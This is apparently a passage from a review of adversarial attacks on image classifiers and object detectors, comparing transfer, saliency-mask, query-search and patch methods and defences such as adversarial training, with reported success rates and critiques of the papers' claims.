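In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*, Wang, He and colleagues try to make an attack less dependent on any single map. They report a mismatch between proxy and target maps in attacks that transform the image, for instance by resizing it, before computing each gradient.

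They then looked for a way to obtain many different maps from one proxy. Cutting an image into blocks and shuffling them changes the map, even after moving the pieces of the map back to their original places. Their attack, BSR, uses this in each of its ten steps:

1. It cuts the current image into 2 by 2 blocks, shuffles them, and rotates each by a random angle of up to 24 degrees, filling any gaps with zeros.
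2. It repeats this to make 20 different versions, and computes the gradient on each.
3. It averages the 20 gradients and takes a step with momentum.

A perturbation that raises the error on all the shuffled versions can't depend on a single arrangement of the evidence. Wang, He and colleagues expect it to work on other networks too, because they think maps vary more between shuffled versions than between networks. The method resembles attacking several proxies at once but needs only one proxy.

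The BSR tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and allowed changes of at most 16 grey levels per pixel. Each of four networks (Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101) served in turn as the proxy. The table gives untargeted success rates averaged over the four proxies, first against the other three networks and then against three adversarially trained ones.

| Attack | Change to the image before each gradient | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
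|---|---|---|---|
| TIM | small shifts | 51.3% | 24.8% |
| DIM | random resizing and padding | 64.9% | 21.6% |
| SIM | scaled pixel values | 73.3% | 38.3% |
| PAM | several paths of altered copies | 79.1% | 45.2% |
| Admix | a little of other photographs mixed in | 82.9% | 44.3% |
| BSR | shuffled and rotated blocks | 94.1% | 56.2% |

BSR led the best competitor by 11 points on both kinds of target. Part of the lead may come from extra computation, since BSR averages gradients over 20 versions of the image per step, while SIM uses five and DIM one. BSR's success rate rose with the number of versions and levelled off at about 20.

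Shuffling and rotation each beat the plain momentum attack on their own, and combining them worked best. Among the grid sizes, rotating the whole image without cutting it did worst. This fits the explanation, since Wang, He and colleagues say that it doesn't disrupt the map. Transfer declined again with more than three blocks per side, which they attribute to more variation than averaging can remove. Even at the chosen settings, Inception-v3 misclassified about 13% of the transformed images before any attack.

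### Similar maps and successful transfer

The BSR paper supports its claim that BSR evens out the maps with example pictures, in which the proxy's and the target's maps look more alike than under other attacks. It doesn't measure the similarity. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025), also relying on pictures, finds that BSR spreads the map over more regions, but that many of them lie outside the object. If so, BSR's high success rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that an attack transfers by covering the parts of the object that all networks use.

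*Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020) measures how consistent each adversarial image's maps are across four networks. It takes the standard deviation of the four values at every pixel and averages the results. Its attack, ABA, imitates motion blur. Compared with two attacks that add noise, ABA's images generally had more consistent maps and also transferred better.

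This is a correlation, and at least three explanations fit it. Consistent maps may cause transfer. Successful transfer may make the maps consistent, because when none of the networks detect evidence for the true class, there are fewer features on which their maps can differ. Or a third factor may produce both. Blur, for example, removes fine detail for every network, which could lower all their scores and leave them with the same coarse shapes.

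BSR doesn't show whether the maps' consistency affects transfer, because shuffling changes the maps and also keeps the perturbation from overfitting to one arrangement of the image. A causal test, which none of these papers includes, would compare perturbations of equal size that lower the proxy's score equally but differ in how consistent they make the maps.

### Recomputing the map

Recomputing the map takes little computation and no queries. Xiang and colleagues' random search lasts at most 60 rounds, so a new mask for every round would require at most 60 maps per photograph. It is harder to decide what to do with pixels that the attack has already changed but the new mask excludes. If the attack keeps those changes, the altered area grows. For example, if every mask covers 30% of the image and the second shares 80% of its area with the first, the two together cover 36%, and each further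 update can add more. If the attack undoes the changes, it loses progress that took queries to make.

Attacks that include the map in their loss, such as Attack on Attention, recompute it at every step. MS-GAGA's saliency-weighted stream instead uses the original image's map throughout.

*Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack* (2022) argues that a fixed guidance map, computed from the original image, can't fully represent the relevant features once the image has changed. Its attack therefore updates the map at each step, but carries over part of the earlier maps so that one unusual gradient doesn't redirect the attack.

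*Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) uses the map's movement. It perturbs a face until the proxy's map shifts to other features, repeats this, and pools all the maps produced along the way. The attacker can't know which facial features the target uses, so the attack treats every feature that appears in these maps as potentially important.

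No published study appears to compare a fixed proxy mask with an updated one on an unseen image classifier. The closest comparison is in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, where Inkawhich et al. (2018) attacked a network that identifies the action in a stack of 11 video frames. They scored each frame by its average gradient magnitude and perturbed one frame at a time, starting with the highest score. One version computed the gradients and scores once, and the other recomputed both after every unsuccessful step.

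At the smallest perturbation, the fixed version reduced the network's accuracy from 74.0% to 25.3%, and the updated version to 3.8%. The updated version needs a backward pass for every frame it changes, but successful attacks changed only about three frames on average.

Most of this gain probably comes from the direction of the changes rather than the choice of frames. Perturbing all 11 frames at once with the original gradient left accuracy at 25.7%, almost the same as with the fixed version, so choosing frames by saliency made the attack sparser but hardly more successful. Updating only the scores, while keeping the original gradient for the changes, would have isolated the effect of the map.

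The advantage also shrank when Inkawhich and colleagues computed the perturbations on the same network and tested them on two others that estimate motion with different algorithms. At the smallest perturbation, the updated attack left accuracy at 62.5% and 65.5%, compared with 65.3% and 68.3% for perturbing every frame at once. The advantage was therefore about three points on these networks, down from 22 on the network that supplied the gradients, even though the attacker could check after each frame whether the updated attack had fooled them. If proxy masks behave in the same way, frequent updates would help an attacker little.

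### Kinds of image and target where the map may fail

The results of the mask experiments with PICA, LMOA and Xiang and colleagues' method aren't given separately for photographs with several objects, so we don't know how often the map fails on them. In one failure from Zhou, Wang and Zhu's tests, a detector marked the screen in the keyboard photograph instead of the keyboard. A classifier's map is specific to a class, so it should make this mistake less often. But even a correct mask for "keyboard" could hinder an untargeted attack, because the easiest wrong label might be "screen", and the pixels that would strengthen that label lie outside the mask.

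The same experiments don't single out classes that networks recognise by their surroundings. Li, Ji and colleagues' test with white backgrounds suggests that such classes would be a problem, but it measured reliance on the background, not the success of a masked attack.

The measurements for adversarially trained targets come from transfer attacks without a mask. BSR's average success rate fell from 94% on ordinary targets to 56% on adversarially trained ones. With Inception-v3 as the proxy, it fooled the ordinary Inception-v4 96.2% of the time and an adversarially trained Inception-v3 only 55.0%, so in this case a difference in training mattered more than a difference in architecture. But a combination of BSR with three of the other transformations, computed on all four proxies at once, fooled the adversarially trained targets 97% to 99% of the time.

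Adversarial training may change which regions a network relies on. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that adversarially trained networks have broader attributions than ordinary networks, and that these attributions follow the meaningful parts of the object. A mask from an ordinary proxy could therefore be too small for an adversarially trained target. The paper also finds that attacks transfer well between two adversarially trained networks, and recommends using one as the proxy when the attacker doesn't know the target.

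Zeng and colleagues' results support that recommendation for ordinary targets. Replacing ResNet50 with a slightly adversarially trained version raised the plain Logit attack's average from 38.6% to 46.0%, and planting the chosen class everywhere raised it to 55.9%. They didn't attack any adversarially trained targets, so their results don't show whether broader planting would also help against those.

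## Other ways to choose where to perturb

A proxy's class-activation map costs no queries, which makes it hard to beat on price. An attacker can instead estimate a map from the target's own answers. This removes any mismatch between two networks, but it uses up queries before the attack has begun. Grouping pixels by colour takes neither queries nor a proxy, and ranking single pixels by a proxy's gradients takes only the proxy. (A segmentation mask, which did slightly better than the proxy's mask in Xiang and colleagues' tests, is also free of queries.)

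### Estimating a map from the target's answers

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, estimate the target's gradient by adding random noise to many copies of an image and recording the score of each copy. If the score tends to be higher when the noise brightens a pixel, that pixel gets a positive gradient. With $z_i$ for the noise in copy $i$, $\sigma$ for its standard deviation and $n$ for the number of copies, the estimate is

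$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_c(x+z_i)\,z_i$$

A single pixel value shows why this takes so many copies. Suppose the clean image scores 0.90, raising the value by 0.1 gives 0.91, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 0.89. With one copy of each kind and $\sigma = 0.1$, the estimate is

$$\frac{0.91 \cdot 0.1 - 0.89 \cdot 0.1}{2 \cdot 0.1^2} = 0.1$$

which is the correct slope. But if the noise happens to raise the value in both copies, the estimate is 9.1. Only a large number of copies evens this out. Subtracting the clean score from each noisy score would give 0.1 in both cases, at the cost of one more query, but the published formula doesn't include that step.

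To reduce the error in the estimated gradient, Zhang and colleagues added noise to only one randomly placed block of the image at a time. They measured the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Without blocks, the similarity was 0.114 with 10,000 noisy copies of the image and 0.205 with 100,000. Using blocks that covered a tenth of the image raised it to 0.385. Such a rough estimate may still be good enough to pick out a region, because averaging over neighbouring pixels removes some of the error.

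The number of queries is harder to get around. Zhang and colleagues use 1,000 copies by default, so one map takes at least 1,000 queries. Xiang and colleagues' random search needed only 452 queries on average to attack ResNet50 without any mask, so making the map would take more queries than the whole attack. Their gradient estimation needed 35,770 queries, and the proxy's mask saved 16,646 of them. A 1,000-query map could save more queries than it uses in that attack if it were about as good as the proxy's.

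Zhang and colleagues also compared several kinds of saliency map in transfer attacks, computing the maps on two proxies, ResNet-101 and Inception-v3, with either exact or estimated gradients. Attacks guided by plain gradients fooled the targets 59% of the time on average. Integrated gradients, one of the two methods that Watson and colleagues tested, did 8 points better. Using estimated instead of exact gradients added 1.4 points, perhaps because the noise in the estimates smooths out details specific to the proxy. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the resulting scores, fooled the targets only 25% of the time.

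The low figure for RISE doesn't show that it finds the wrong regions, because a RISE map rates the importance of each place but doesn't indicate whether to brighten or darken it, while a gradient does both. The comparison also leaves out class-activation maps, although they would have been easy to compute on the proxies. The absolute figures are odd because the vision transformer was the easiest target to fool, at 81% even with plain gradients, whereas transformers were the hardest in most of the other transfer tests with convolutional proxies.

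When the target returns only labels, Zhang and colleagues replace the score with the distance between the predicted and true labels in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. Mistaking a husky for a teapot therefore counts as a larger error than mistaking it for a wolf. They attacked Google's Vision API with 50 photographs and at most 10,000 queries each, feeding the estimated gradient into the momentum attack. At three distortion limits, they fooled it on 41, 33 and 25 photographs, compared with 32, 17 and 14 for Triangle Attack, the best competitor.

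All the attacks in that test had the same access and the same query limit, so the comparison is fair, though small. It provides little evidence about how to choose regions, because the estimated gradient determines both the location and the direction of every change, and none of the competing attacks used a proxy.

### Small sets of sufficient pixels

*Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) presents BlackCAtt, an attack on object detectors that can change only pixels in a small set that is enough for the detection on its own. It finds this set with an existing tool, ReX, which hides parts of the picture, ranks the pixels by their effect on the result, and then finds a minimal set that still produces the detection when everything else is masked.

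On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, 62% of these sets were at least partly outside the detector's bounding box. Blurring, shifting or adding noise to the part inside the box removed 7.8% of the detections made by YOLO, a fast single-stage detector. Doing the same to the part outside removed 3.3%, while changing about a third as many pixels. A map that only outlines the object would miss the part outside.

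Navaratnarajah and colleagues then ran three existing query attacks on YOLO with and without the restriction, under the same limits on perturbation and iterations. Square Attack and PRFA change rectangles, and Sparse-RS changes 0.5% of the pixels. The table gives success rates without the restriction, then with it.

| Attack | Remove a detection | Change its label | Add a false detection |
|---|---|---|---|
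| Square Attack | 27.7% → 24.0% | 5.4% → 1.3% | 79.2% → 70.4% |
| PRFA | 17.7% → 11.2% | 0.2% → 0.3% | 55.6% → 56.4% |
| Sparse-RS | 76.9% → 64.1% | 5.6% → 3.2% | 88.2% → 73.7% |

The restriction lowered success in seven of the nine comparisons, and the two gains were under one point. But it made the changes less visible. This is almost automatic for Square Attack, because the unrestricted version alters nearly every pixel. Sparse-RS changed the same number of pixels in both versions, yet LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference, still fell from 0.241 to 0.065 when the attack was used to remove detections.

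The restriction doesn't save queries overall. Successful removals with Sparse-RS took an average of 432 queries without the restriction and 268 with it, but finding the pixels first takes about 2,125. An attacker can reuse the same pixels for all three goals, but the unrestricted Sparse-RS averages for those goals add up to 1,466 queries, fewer than the search for the pixels alone.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues offer an explanation for the failures that also applies to classifiers. An image may contain several separate sets of pixels, each sufficient on its own. If a network can recognise a dog from either its head or its body, it may still recognise the dog after an attacker destroys the head. The attacker needs to disturb every such set, but a map of one sufficient set shows only that set. Their comparison included neither a proxy's map nor a random region of the same size, so it doesn't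 show whether a region found with 2,125 queries is better than one from a proxy, which requires no queries to the target.

### Grouping pixels by colour

Neighbouring pixels of similar colour often belong to the same part of a scene, and an attacker can group them into superpixels without using any network. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) uses these groups to decide which pixels to change together. It still perturbs the whole image, starting by raising every pixel value by $\epsilon$. It then reverses the sign of the perturbation in one superpixel and one colour channel at a time, and keeps each reversal unless the target's scores show that it made the attack worse. After trying all the superpixels, it divides the image into about four times as many and goes through those.

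Square Attack works in much the same way but perturbs randomly placed squares. Oe and colleagues compared it with Superpixel Attack on 19 ImageNet classifiers, all but one of them adversarially trained, using the same 5,000 images and a perturbation limit of 4/255 of the brightness range. After 1,000 iterations, Superpixel Attack had a higher success rate on all 19, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. After 100 iterations, its average lead was 3.1 points, but the two attacks tied on the one classifier without adversarial training, a ResNet-50. The success rates include images that the classifiers got wrong before any attack, so they overstate how many correct answers the attacks changed.

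The two attacks have the same access and budgets, but they also differ in how they search. A separate test on one ResNet-18 kept the search the same and varied only the shape of the groups, from equal squares to scattered patches of a single colour. Compact groups of even colour worked best, so the shape of the groups does seem to matter, at least on that network.

Superpixels show which pixels belong together but not which ones the classifier uses, so they are not a direct alternative to a class-activation map. Dong and colleagues had already combined the two kinds of information in a white-box attack. Oe and colleagues didn't try their search inside a proxy's mask.

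### Ranking single pixels with a proxy

A class-activation map is coarse, but an attacker can get finer information from the same proxy network. *GreedyPixel* ranks every pixel by the size of the proxy's gradient at that pixel, added up over the three colour channels. Starting with the highest-ranked pixel, the attack uses eight queries per pixel to try every combination of raising or lowering the three channels by $\epsilon$. It keeps the best combination if it brings the target closer to a mistake. Going once through a 224-by-224-pixel image would take 401,408 queries, so with a limit of 20,000 the attack reaches only the 2,500 highest-ranked pixels, or about 5% of the image.

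According to the paper, the ranking beats a random order if the gradients of the proxy and target point in similar directions at each pixel. This condition is stricter than necessary. The large gradients only have to fall on the same pixels in both networks, because the attack tries both signs in every channel. Even a proxy whose gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions to the target's would produce an equally good ranking.

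The test against a random order is the cleanest comparison of this kind because only the ranking changes. It targeted an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Source of the ranking | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own gradients | 86.1% | 7,826 |
| ConvNeXt proxy | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| Swin proxy | 59.2% | 13,242 |
| ResNet-18 proxy | 57.6% | 13,563 |
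| Random order | 54.9% | 14,149 |

The best proxy's ranking gained 5 points over a random order, about a sixth of the 31 points gained by ranking with the target's own gradients. ResNet-18, the proxy most similar to the target in architecture, did worst.

An ordinary proxy, one without adversarial training, might guide the attack better. The attack uses adversarially trained proxies on the grounds that their gradients follow edges and textures, which makes the changes less visible. But the target was an ordinary network, which may rely on different pixels from those proxies. The experiments don't show whether an ordinary proxy would do better, because they used random orders in place of ordinary proxies.

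*GreedyPixel* also tests the ranking as a mask on CIFAR-10. The attack goes through only the top pixels, then returns to the start of the list. It either keeps the list fixed or recomputes it from the altered image at each return. The table gives success rates for lists from the target itself and from a proxy. Without any restriction, all the attacks succeeded.

| Pixels tried before each return | Target's list, fixed | Target's list, updated | Proxy's list, fixed | Proxy's list, updated |
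|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 50.3% | 97.4% | 29.9% | 40.0% |
| About 30% | 90.3% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 91.6% |
| About 50% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 98.8% |

With a fixed list of 10% of the pixels, the attack did 20 points worse using a proxy than using the target, but with half the pixels it did only one point worse. A larger mask evidently makes up for much of the mismatch between the networks. Updating the 10% list added 47 points when the gradients came from the target but only 10 when they came from the proxy. Inkawhich and colleagues found the same pattern for video frames. These results are for lists of single pixels on tiny images, and the attacks with full access may have had no query limit, so the figures for a class-activation map could differ.

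The paper also argues that a map of whole regions would be less efficient here, because it gives every pixel in a region the same priority. The paper doesn't test this claim, but it is plausible. This attack would need 2,048 queries to cover the 256 pixels in one cell of VGG-16's grid, so 20,000 queries would cover fewer than ten cells.

The search itself matters more than the ranking, however. In Oe and colleagues' tests, Square Attack left the ordinary ResNet-50 wrong on 84.6% of images after 1,000 iterations, under the same limit of 4/255. If the network was already wrong on about a quarter of them, as is usual for ResNet-50, Square Attack overturned about 80% of its correct answers. It did so without a proxy and with a twentieth of the pixel-by-pixel attack's query limit. The two papers used different samples of images, but that can't explain such a large gap. The pixel-by-pixel attack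 does have the advantage of nearly invisible noise, because it alters so little of the picture.

### Where to put a visible patch

A patch attack makes a visible change by completely replacing a small area of the image. Choosing where to put the patch is harder than choosing a mask, because a mask can cover several regions and the attack can ignore useless pixels in it, while a patch has only one position. A 32-by-32-pixel patch covers 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image and can be placed in 37,249 positions.

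In *Seeing Isn’t Believing*, Kazoom, Goldberg and colleagues use a proxy network, ResNet-50, to choose where to place a patch. They compute its Grad-CAM map for the label they want the target to give, and centre the patch on the map's highest point. A generator network then turns an ordinary picture, such as a small photograph of a dog, into a patch that still looks like the original but pushes the target towards the chosen label.

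The other positions compared were the centre of the image and a random place. The table gives their success rates on ImageNet for patches of 32 by 32 pixels, with those for 64 by 64 in brackets.

| Target | Centre | Random | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 91.5% (79.7%) | 29.5% (14.6%) | 99.7% (99.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | 4.8% (50.5%) | 5.0% (8.7%) | 97.8% (100.0%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.7% (79.9%) | 2.7% (87.9%) | 98.4% (100.0%) |
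| ViT-B/32 | 98.0% (83.9%) | 22.3% (27.6%) | 33.4% (99.9%) |
| ViT-L/16 | 65.9% (67.9%) | 22.3% (44.2%) | 95.4% (99.9%) |
| Swin-B/16 | 67.8% (81.9%) | 6.7% (19.6%) | 99.3% (99.8%) |

Taken at face value, this is the strongest evidence for using a proxy's map. Grad-CAM did best in 11 of the 12 combinations of target and patch size, and the targets included both transformers and convolutional networks. The exception was the small patch on ViT-B/32, where placing the patch at the centre beat Grad-CAM by 65 points. On German traffic signs, which mostly fill the middle of the picture, Grad-CAM reached 90% to 99%, the centre 42% to 96% and random places 1% to 36%.

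But the figures are inconsistent. For small patches in random places, the results for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 are identical to two decimals on both reported measures. Enlarging a central patch made it less effective against three of the six targets. Most seriously, an appendix comparing training objectives seems to use the same setting as the larger patch on ViT-B/16, since the initial accuracy and Grad-CAM result are the same. In the appendix, the full method succeeded 99.9% of the time at the centre and 97.9% in random places, but the main table gives 79.9% and 87.9%. If the appendix is right, the position made almost no difference.

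The claim that the attack is black-box is also doubtful. The proxy determines where to perturb, but the generator is trained to minimise an error computed from the target's output. Training it in the usual way requires the target's gradients, and Kazoom and colleagues do not describe a way to estimate them from queries. When the target is ResNet-50, the proxy also has the same architecture and possibly the same weights.

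An attacker who can query the target may not need a map to choose where to place a patch. ResNet-50's last feature maps have only 7 by 7 cells, so its Grad-CAM map distinguishes about 49 locations. The attacker could try a finished patch at each location with 49 queries and see directly how well it works on the target.

### Searching for the position with queries

Several attacks search for a patch's position and content together, using only the target's scores. Patch-RS uses random search to find one connected patch. IMPACT uses an evolutionary algorithm and allows irregular patches in several pieces. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) replaces the patch with thin, plain-coloured bars that look like scratches.

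The search first adds bars one at a time, each time trying 25 at random positions and angles and keeping the one that lowers the original label's score the most. Once the bars cover the allowed area, it removes one bar at a time and tries 25 replacements, accepting those that help. At the 1% setting, each bar in an untargeted attack is 24 pixels long and one pixel wide, so about 20 bars cover the allowed area.

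Gupta and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet pictures, perturbing a nominal 1% of the area with at most 10,000 queries. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Target and goal | STROKE | IMPACT | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, any wrong label | 92.8% (1,469) | 90.0% (1,518) | 88.2% (1,990) |
| VGG-16, any wrong label | 100.0% (231) | 94.6% (1,310) | 92.4% (1,562) |
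| ViT-B/16, any wrong label | 95.8% (1,106) | 88.4% (1,652) | 86.2% (2,175) |
| ResNet-50, chosen label | 31.8% (8,183) | 38.4% (8,239) | 10.8% (9,359) |
| VGG-16, chosen label | 71.8% (5,255) | 27.6% (8,893) | 16.6% (9,073) |
| ViT-B/16, chosen label | 69.6% (6,086) | 30.6% (8,553) | 9.2% (9,456) |

The area limits are only roughly equal. STROKE switches phases when the average coverage of a batch of images reaches the limit, so the strokes on a single picture may cover more than 1%. A fairer rerun on ResNet-50, with a 2% area limit, used the same hardware and query-counting method for all three attacks. STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of the pictures with 796 queries on average, IMPACT on 95.8% with 839, and Patch-RS on 92.4% with 1,557. STROKE's lead over IMPACT was small, but it took 0.22 seconds per picture, while IMPACT took 22.5 seconds.

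Both attacks that split the area into pieces beat the single patch in every row. With 20 small pieces, a few bad positions hardly matter, and the search can replace them later, so a map helps less than it would with a patch that must start in the right place.

Kazoom and colleagues report that their patch generator produced the chosen label in 93.8% of attacks on ResNet-50, using about 2% of the picture. STROKE did so in 43.0% of attacks with the same area and dataset, but the two tests differed in most other ways. The generator paints a detailed pattern and apparently learns from the target's gradients, whereas STROKE uses plain bars and 10,000 queries.

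None of these query searches starts from a proxy's map, although it would be easy to try. STROKE draws the centre of each bar with equal probability from the whole picture. It could instead draw the centre in proportion to the map's values, as SimBA+ does with a proxy's gradients. This would need no extra queries and would exclude almost none of the picture. The same change cut SimBA's queries by 14% to 19%, which may be a fair guess at what a map could save STROKE.

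## Detection, compression and other defences

Patches and scratches are easy to see. An attacker who wants a change to go unnoticed has another reason to use a class-activation map, because confining the noise to one region leaves the rest of the image unchanged. But the confined noise may be stronger, and it falls on the object, where people look.

The effect of a mask on the perturbation's strength depends on the attack's budget. If an attacker changes each of $n$ pixel values by the same amount $a$, the $L_2$ size of the perturbation is $a\sqrt{n}$. An $L_\infty$ budget limits $a$, so changing only the pixels inside a mask that covers a quarter of the image halves the $L_2$ size. An $L_2$ budget limits $a\sqrt{n}$, so a mask covering a share $m$ of the image lets the attacker increase the change to each remaining value by a factor of $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is a doubling for the quarter-image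 mask.

### Whether confined noise is harder to see

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Attack*, ran two existing query attacks on Inception v3 with and without a mask. The mask came from a network that finds eye-catching objects, not from a proxy classifier. No pixel value could change by more than 5% of the brightness range. The table gives results for 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with at most 10,000 queries per photograph. MAD is the distortion measure that Xiang and colleagues also used. Dai and colleagues treat distortion with a score of 30 or less as practically invisible.

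| Attack | Success rate | Success with MAD of 30 or less | Pixels changed | Average MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 2.4% | 99.0% | 57.7 |
| Square Attack, masked | 96.0% | 22.8% | 34.3% | 38.7 |
| Parsimonious Attack | 98.5% | 14.8% | 100.0% | 53.0 |
| Parsimonious Attack, masked | 96.0% | 12.6% | 35.5% | 45.4 |

The mask lowered the average distortion of both attacks but also reduced their success rates by 2.5 to 3.6 points. Average distortion stayed well above 30 for both, and the Parsimonious Attack produced slightly fewer practically invisible successes with the mask than without it.

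A more careful search made a much larger difference. Dai and colleagues' own attack perturbs one block of pixels at a time, splits the most damaging block into smaller ones, and stops as soon as the target misclassifies the image. On 1,000 photographs, it changed 3.8% of the pixels with the mask (MAD 12.9) and 4.2% without it (MAD 16.4). When they confined it to the area outside the mask, it changed 6.5% of the pixels (MAD 21.6), and its success rate was 78.2%, compared with 95.5% for the whole image. The salient region is therefore a better place to attack than the background, but a search that changes few pixels finds most of the good places without a mask.

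MAD is a formula, though, and none of the steps Xiang and colleagues list for computing it gives extra weight to places that attract attention. They argue that noise is easier to notice on a smooth background, which favours attacking the object. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) does the opposite, allowing a perturbation ten times as large in the background as in the foreground. Its attack uses DeepGaze II, a model of where people look, to check whether the background becomes more conspicuous. Moderately strengthening the control on conspicuousness hardly weakened the attack. Both arguments could hold for different pictures, since noise shows up more on a clear sky than on gravel or leaves.

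### ECLIPSE

Panebianco and colleagues asked people to judge the noise produced by their attack, ECLIPSE. They also tested whether the noise survived compression and evaded an automatic detector. ECLIPSE is a targeted attack that uses DenseNet201 as the proxy and ResNet152V2 as the target. It needs the target's score for the chosen class.

The attack computes one Grad-CAM map on the proxy and then repeats the following steps, at most 1,000 times:

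1. It picks a batch of pixel values inside the current mask, raises each one separately, and queries the target to see how the score of the chosen class responds.
2. It blurs the resulting gradient estimates, so that each measurement also moves the neighbouring pixels.
3. It takes a step along the blurred gradient and keeps the new image only if the score rises.
4. It raises the mask's threshold by 0.01, up to a maximum of 0.5.

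The attack stops once the score of the chosen class passes 0.5. The mask starts as the whole image and shrinks over the first 50 rounds. If the mask falls below a minimum size, or if the search has sampled more than three quarters of it, the attack returns to the whole image. The threshold rises in the printed algorithm but falls in the paper's prose description. A rising threshold is needed for the paper's stated purpose of focusing on increasingly relevant areas.

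Blurring makes each query go further. With a common 3-by-3 blur, a measured slope of 16 surrounded by zeros becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2 & 1\\ 2 & 4 & 2\\ 1 & 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

One measurement then moves nine pixels. This works if neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, and it produces smoother noise.

ECLIPSE favours the masked region but can also add noise outside it. The mask limits where the attack estimates gradients at each step, but the algorithm also reuses estimates from earlier steps, including some from outside the current mask.

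Panebianco and colleagues compared ECLIPSE with Square Attack, SimBA, and SimBA-DCT, a version of SimBA that changes frequencies instead of single pixels. Each attack tried to get 150 pictures of cats classified as "dog". They also removed ECLIPSE's mask and its blurring one at a time to isolate the effect of each.

| Attack | Lost less than 0.3 confidence after JPEG | Lost less than 0.05 | Detector's AUC |
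|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 89.33% | 18.67% | 0.50 |
| ECLIPSE without the mask | 90.00% | 16.00% | 0.71 |
| ECLIPSE without blurring | 24.00% | 0.67% | 0.68 |
| Square Attack | 26.67% | 15.33% | 0.96 |
| SimBA | 4.00% | 2.00% | 0.63 |
| SimBA-DCT | 4.67% | 1.33% | 0.73 |

JPEG compression discards fine detail, so smooth noise should survive it better. The table supports this, since removing the blurring cut the low-loss share from 89% to 24%. Removing the mask made no real difference, so the mask doesn't explain ECLIPSE's advantage under compression.

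Panebianco and colleagues describe the 89% as the share of successful attacks after compression, but a small loss of confidence can undo an attack that stops just above 0.5. A picture that scores 0.52 for "dog" and loses 0.15 ends at 0.37, and the target may well classify it as a cat again. On the stricter measure, which is closer to real success, ECLIPSE kept 28 of 150 pictures and Square Attack kept 23.

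The detector looked for traces of tampering in each picture's frequencies. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well it separated clean from attacked pictures, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The mask did help the attack here, lowering the detector's AUC from 0.71 to chance level. A smaller disturbed area may leave a weaker trace in the whole picture's frequencies. The result covers one type of detector, and another might still find the noise.

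In the survey, 127 people rated how altered each picture looked. They gave one of the two lowest ratings, "not altered" or "slightly visible", in 82% of cases for SimBA-DCT, 63% for ECLIPSE, 27% for SimBA and 9% for Square Attack. The mask hid the noise from the detector but did not noticeably hide it from people. When they compared ECLIPSE with and without the mask directly, more than 60% saw no difference. More than half found the alterations more visible with blurring than without it.

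Those ratings come from pictures with changes limited to 5% of the brightness range, while the compression and detection tests allowed changes of up to 10%. No single set of pictures passed all three tests.

ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries, compared with 9,880 without the mask and 12,870 without blurring. The mask reduced the median by 18%, which is modest compared with the variation between pictures, as the middle half of the query counts spanned more than 11,000. Square Attack and SimBA-DCT both used fewer queries, although Square Attack failed on 13 of the 150 pictures.

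These results come from one proxy, one target and one change of label. Cats and dogs have heads, legs and fur in similar places, so a map that finds the animal suits both classes. Getting a cat classified as a teapot would be a harder test of the mask. Panebianco and colleagues also did not try a random or centred mask, which might have fooled the detector just as well.

### Why hiding the target's maps doesn't help

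A service could refuse to publish heat maps that explain its answers. This wouldn't stop any of the mask attacks, because their maps come from the proxy.

Keeping the target classifier secret only prevents the attacker from checking the proxy's map against the target's. An attacker who distrusts the proxy can estimate the target's map from its output scores, as Zhang and colleagues did, though this takes 1,000 or more queries per image. Because the defender never sees the attacker's work on the proxy, they can only interfere with the queries and the finished image, or change the target.

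### Adversarial training and input transformations

Adversarial training changes the target network itself, and can weaken both the starting image made on a proxy and the search that follows. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared an ordinary ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation limit of 4/255 of the brightness range. Square Attack's success rate fell from 79.04% on the ordinary network to 16.06% on the adversarially trained one. No transfer attack reached 3% on the adversarially trained network, although AutoAttack, a strong white-box attack, still succeeded 43.84% of the time.

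Newer training methods with extensive data augmentation reduced Square Attack's success rate to about 9%. None of the tested attacks used a mask, so the results don't show whether a proxy's class-activation map still helps against models trained this way.

An attacker can respond by choosing an adversarially trained proxy. This raised the success rate of BASES, an attack that combines several proxies with queries, from 1.26% to 12.55% against the most robust target, a Swin transformer. Against an ordinary target, robust proxies lowered success by an average of 35 percentage points across all attacks. An attacker who doesn't know how the service trained its network therefore risks choosing the wrong kind of proxy.

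Djilani and colleagues also found a weakness in a defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. The defence ranked second against white-box attacks, but several black-box attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training. The researchers suspect this is because the ordinary network resembles the attacker's proxies.

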